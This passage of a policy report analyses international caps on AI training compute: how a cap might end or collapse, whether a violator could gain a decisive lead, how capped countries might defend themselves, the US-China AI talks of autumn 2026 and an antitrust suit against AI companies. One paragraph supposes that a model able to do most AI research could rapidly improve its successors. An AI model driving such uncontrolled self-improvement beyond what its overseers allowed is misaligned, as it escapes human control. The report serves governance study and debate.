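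If governments lowered the cap each year to offset better methods, those methods would accumulate along with chips. MIRI's proposed limits on research and chip production would reduce the build-up of both.

The usual reply is that the jump would take AI roughly to where it would have been without a cap, only later. The delay is valuable if researchers use it to learn how to control AI. But they would have fewer intermediate systems to study, and people would have less chance to get used to each improvement. The objection is serious for anyone who thinks safety research depends on studying steadily stronger models. It matters less to MIRI, which thinks existing models are already hard enough to understand and align.

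Governments could plan to end a cap gradually by raising the limit in steps, as Finke recommends. An unplanned collapse would be much more dangerous, because each side would know the other was about to exceed the limit. Scher and colleagues recognise that leaders might eventually have to choose between the risk that somebody secretly builds superintelligence and the risk of leaving the agreement and building it themselves.

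If a cap collapsed, the United States could immediately train much larger models than China could, because American companies hold most of the world's AI computing power. Chinese leaders might therefore demand a limit on existing chip stocks before agreeing to any cap. American leaders might support a cap because it left their advantage intact.

### A small violation and a decisive lead

The relation that Mertens and colleagues found between compute and test scores suggests that a small violation of the cap would usually bring a small gain. On their figures, doubling the compute would raise a score of 50 per cent only to about 56 per cent. This weakens the objection that a country could gain a decisive advantage by training a model slightly above the cap. To get far ahead, it would need to exceed the cap by a wide margin.

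Under Aguirre's cap, a run that large would take a cluster that inspectors could probably find. MIRI's lower cap leaves more room for cheating, since a hidden cluster of 10,000 H100s could exceed it a hundredfold in less than a year. But other countries would still have models trained before the agreement, some with nearly 10^27 FLOP. At first the violator might only be catching up with them.

Test scores could be a poor guide if there is a point at which AI can do most AI research. A model just past that point might improve its successors quickly, so a small violation could turn into a large lead.

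Even a large lead would be decisive only if the violator could use it to stop everyone else. Aguirre argues that most of the obvious ways to do this, such as superior weapons or cyberattacks, would lead to war. Other governments could also abandon the cap and start training in their own declared data centres. That might prevent the violator from dominating them, but it would restart the race the cap had stopped. Scher and colleagues instead rely on detecting violations early and on governments being willing to intervene.

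### Defence with capped AI

If a violator succeeded, countries that had obeyed the cap might have to defend themselves with weaker AI. Bessent's argument for keeping the American lead is based on this fear, and he pointed to Chinese models that attackers already use in cyberattacks. How much this disadvantage matters depends on what defenders would still have.

| Training cap | New models that defenders could train | Existing models they could use |
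|---|---|---|
| 10^27 FLOP | Models using about as much compute as GPT-6 Astra | All of them |
| 10^26 FLOP | Models similar to Claude Opus 4.6 | Larger ones only if exempt |
| 10^25 FLOP | Models using about half of GPT-4's compute, with better methods | Larger ones only if exempt |
| 10^24 FLOP (MIRI) | Models using a quarter of DeepSeek-R1's compute, with approved methods | All of them, with limited further training |

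Defenders could also run these models at very large scale. Aguirre's inference cap would allow a single system to use millions of copies to look for software weaknesses and repair them. MIRI would set no general limit on inference.

The exemption for existing models is especially important under a low cap. Without it, countries that complied would have to give up their best systems, while a violator might have kept a copy. The exemption would leave compliant countries with a strong defence at first, but that defence would slowly become outdated because MIRI would allow only modest upgrades. Aguirre's cap would let defenders keep training better models, but potential attackers could train them too.

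Aguirre argues that governments can improve their security without building AGI. He proposes a national project on the scale of the Apollo programme, in which AI tools would rewrite existing software so that people could prove it was secure. Programmers could also prove that the software contained particular safeguards, such as an off switch. Much of this work needs specialised tools that would fit under his cap. The project would help more against cyberattacks than against physical weapons.

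Scher and colleagues are less optimistic about defence. Some weapons, possibly including biological ones, may be cheap to use and nearly impossible to defend against. Even where defence eventually has the advantage, as it may in computer security, attackers could strike before defenders have protected everything. This weakens the case for staying ahead of rivals, because a better AI might not protect its owner from such weapons. It also means a single successful violation could be catastrophic, so MIRI's plan depends much more on preventing violations than on surviving them.

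### The talks of autumn 2026

The United States and China have begun to discuss AI, but they have not announced any limit on training. At a summit in Washington in September 2026, they agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents and to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) reports that they also agreed to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which the White House said would meet by November.

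On 10 November Bessent said he expected the United States and China to share best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping people in charge of the technology. He also warned against illusions about the two countries' differences, the Straits Times reports. A week later, neither government had publicly explained who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

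Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi called for AI to stay under human control, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). Bessent said afterwards that the leaders had agreed that people should always be involved in military decisions made with AI, but Voice of America found no such agreement in the written statements released after the talks. Ng (2026) reports in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* that the disputes over AI chips and export controls remained. The leaders were due to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

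These talks resemble the confidence-building that Scher and colleagues would start with. Sharing test methods could be particularly useful, because officials who saw the same dangerous behaviour in their own models might become less confident that they could control them. But a government that still hoped to win the race could agree to everything announced so far. It would give up much more by disclosing how many chips it had or letting a rival's inspectors into its data centres.

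### The antitrust suit

Companies that want to slow down before governments act face a legal risk. The Associated Press reported that chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI on 18 September 2026. They alleged that the companies' leaders had made an illegal agreement among competitors by publicly supporting slower AI development. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had asked the US government for a narrow antitrust waiver so that companies could discuss safety. Sam Altman of OpenAI had said that safety work didn't need to wait for one.

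A cap imposed by law would largely avoid this problem, because each company would be obeying the government instead of making a deal with its competitors. Voluntary limits, such as OpenAI's proposal on perplexity, are more exposed to it. Even if a court allowed them, American companies still could not bind a Chinese competitor that refused to take part.
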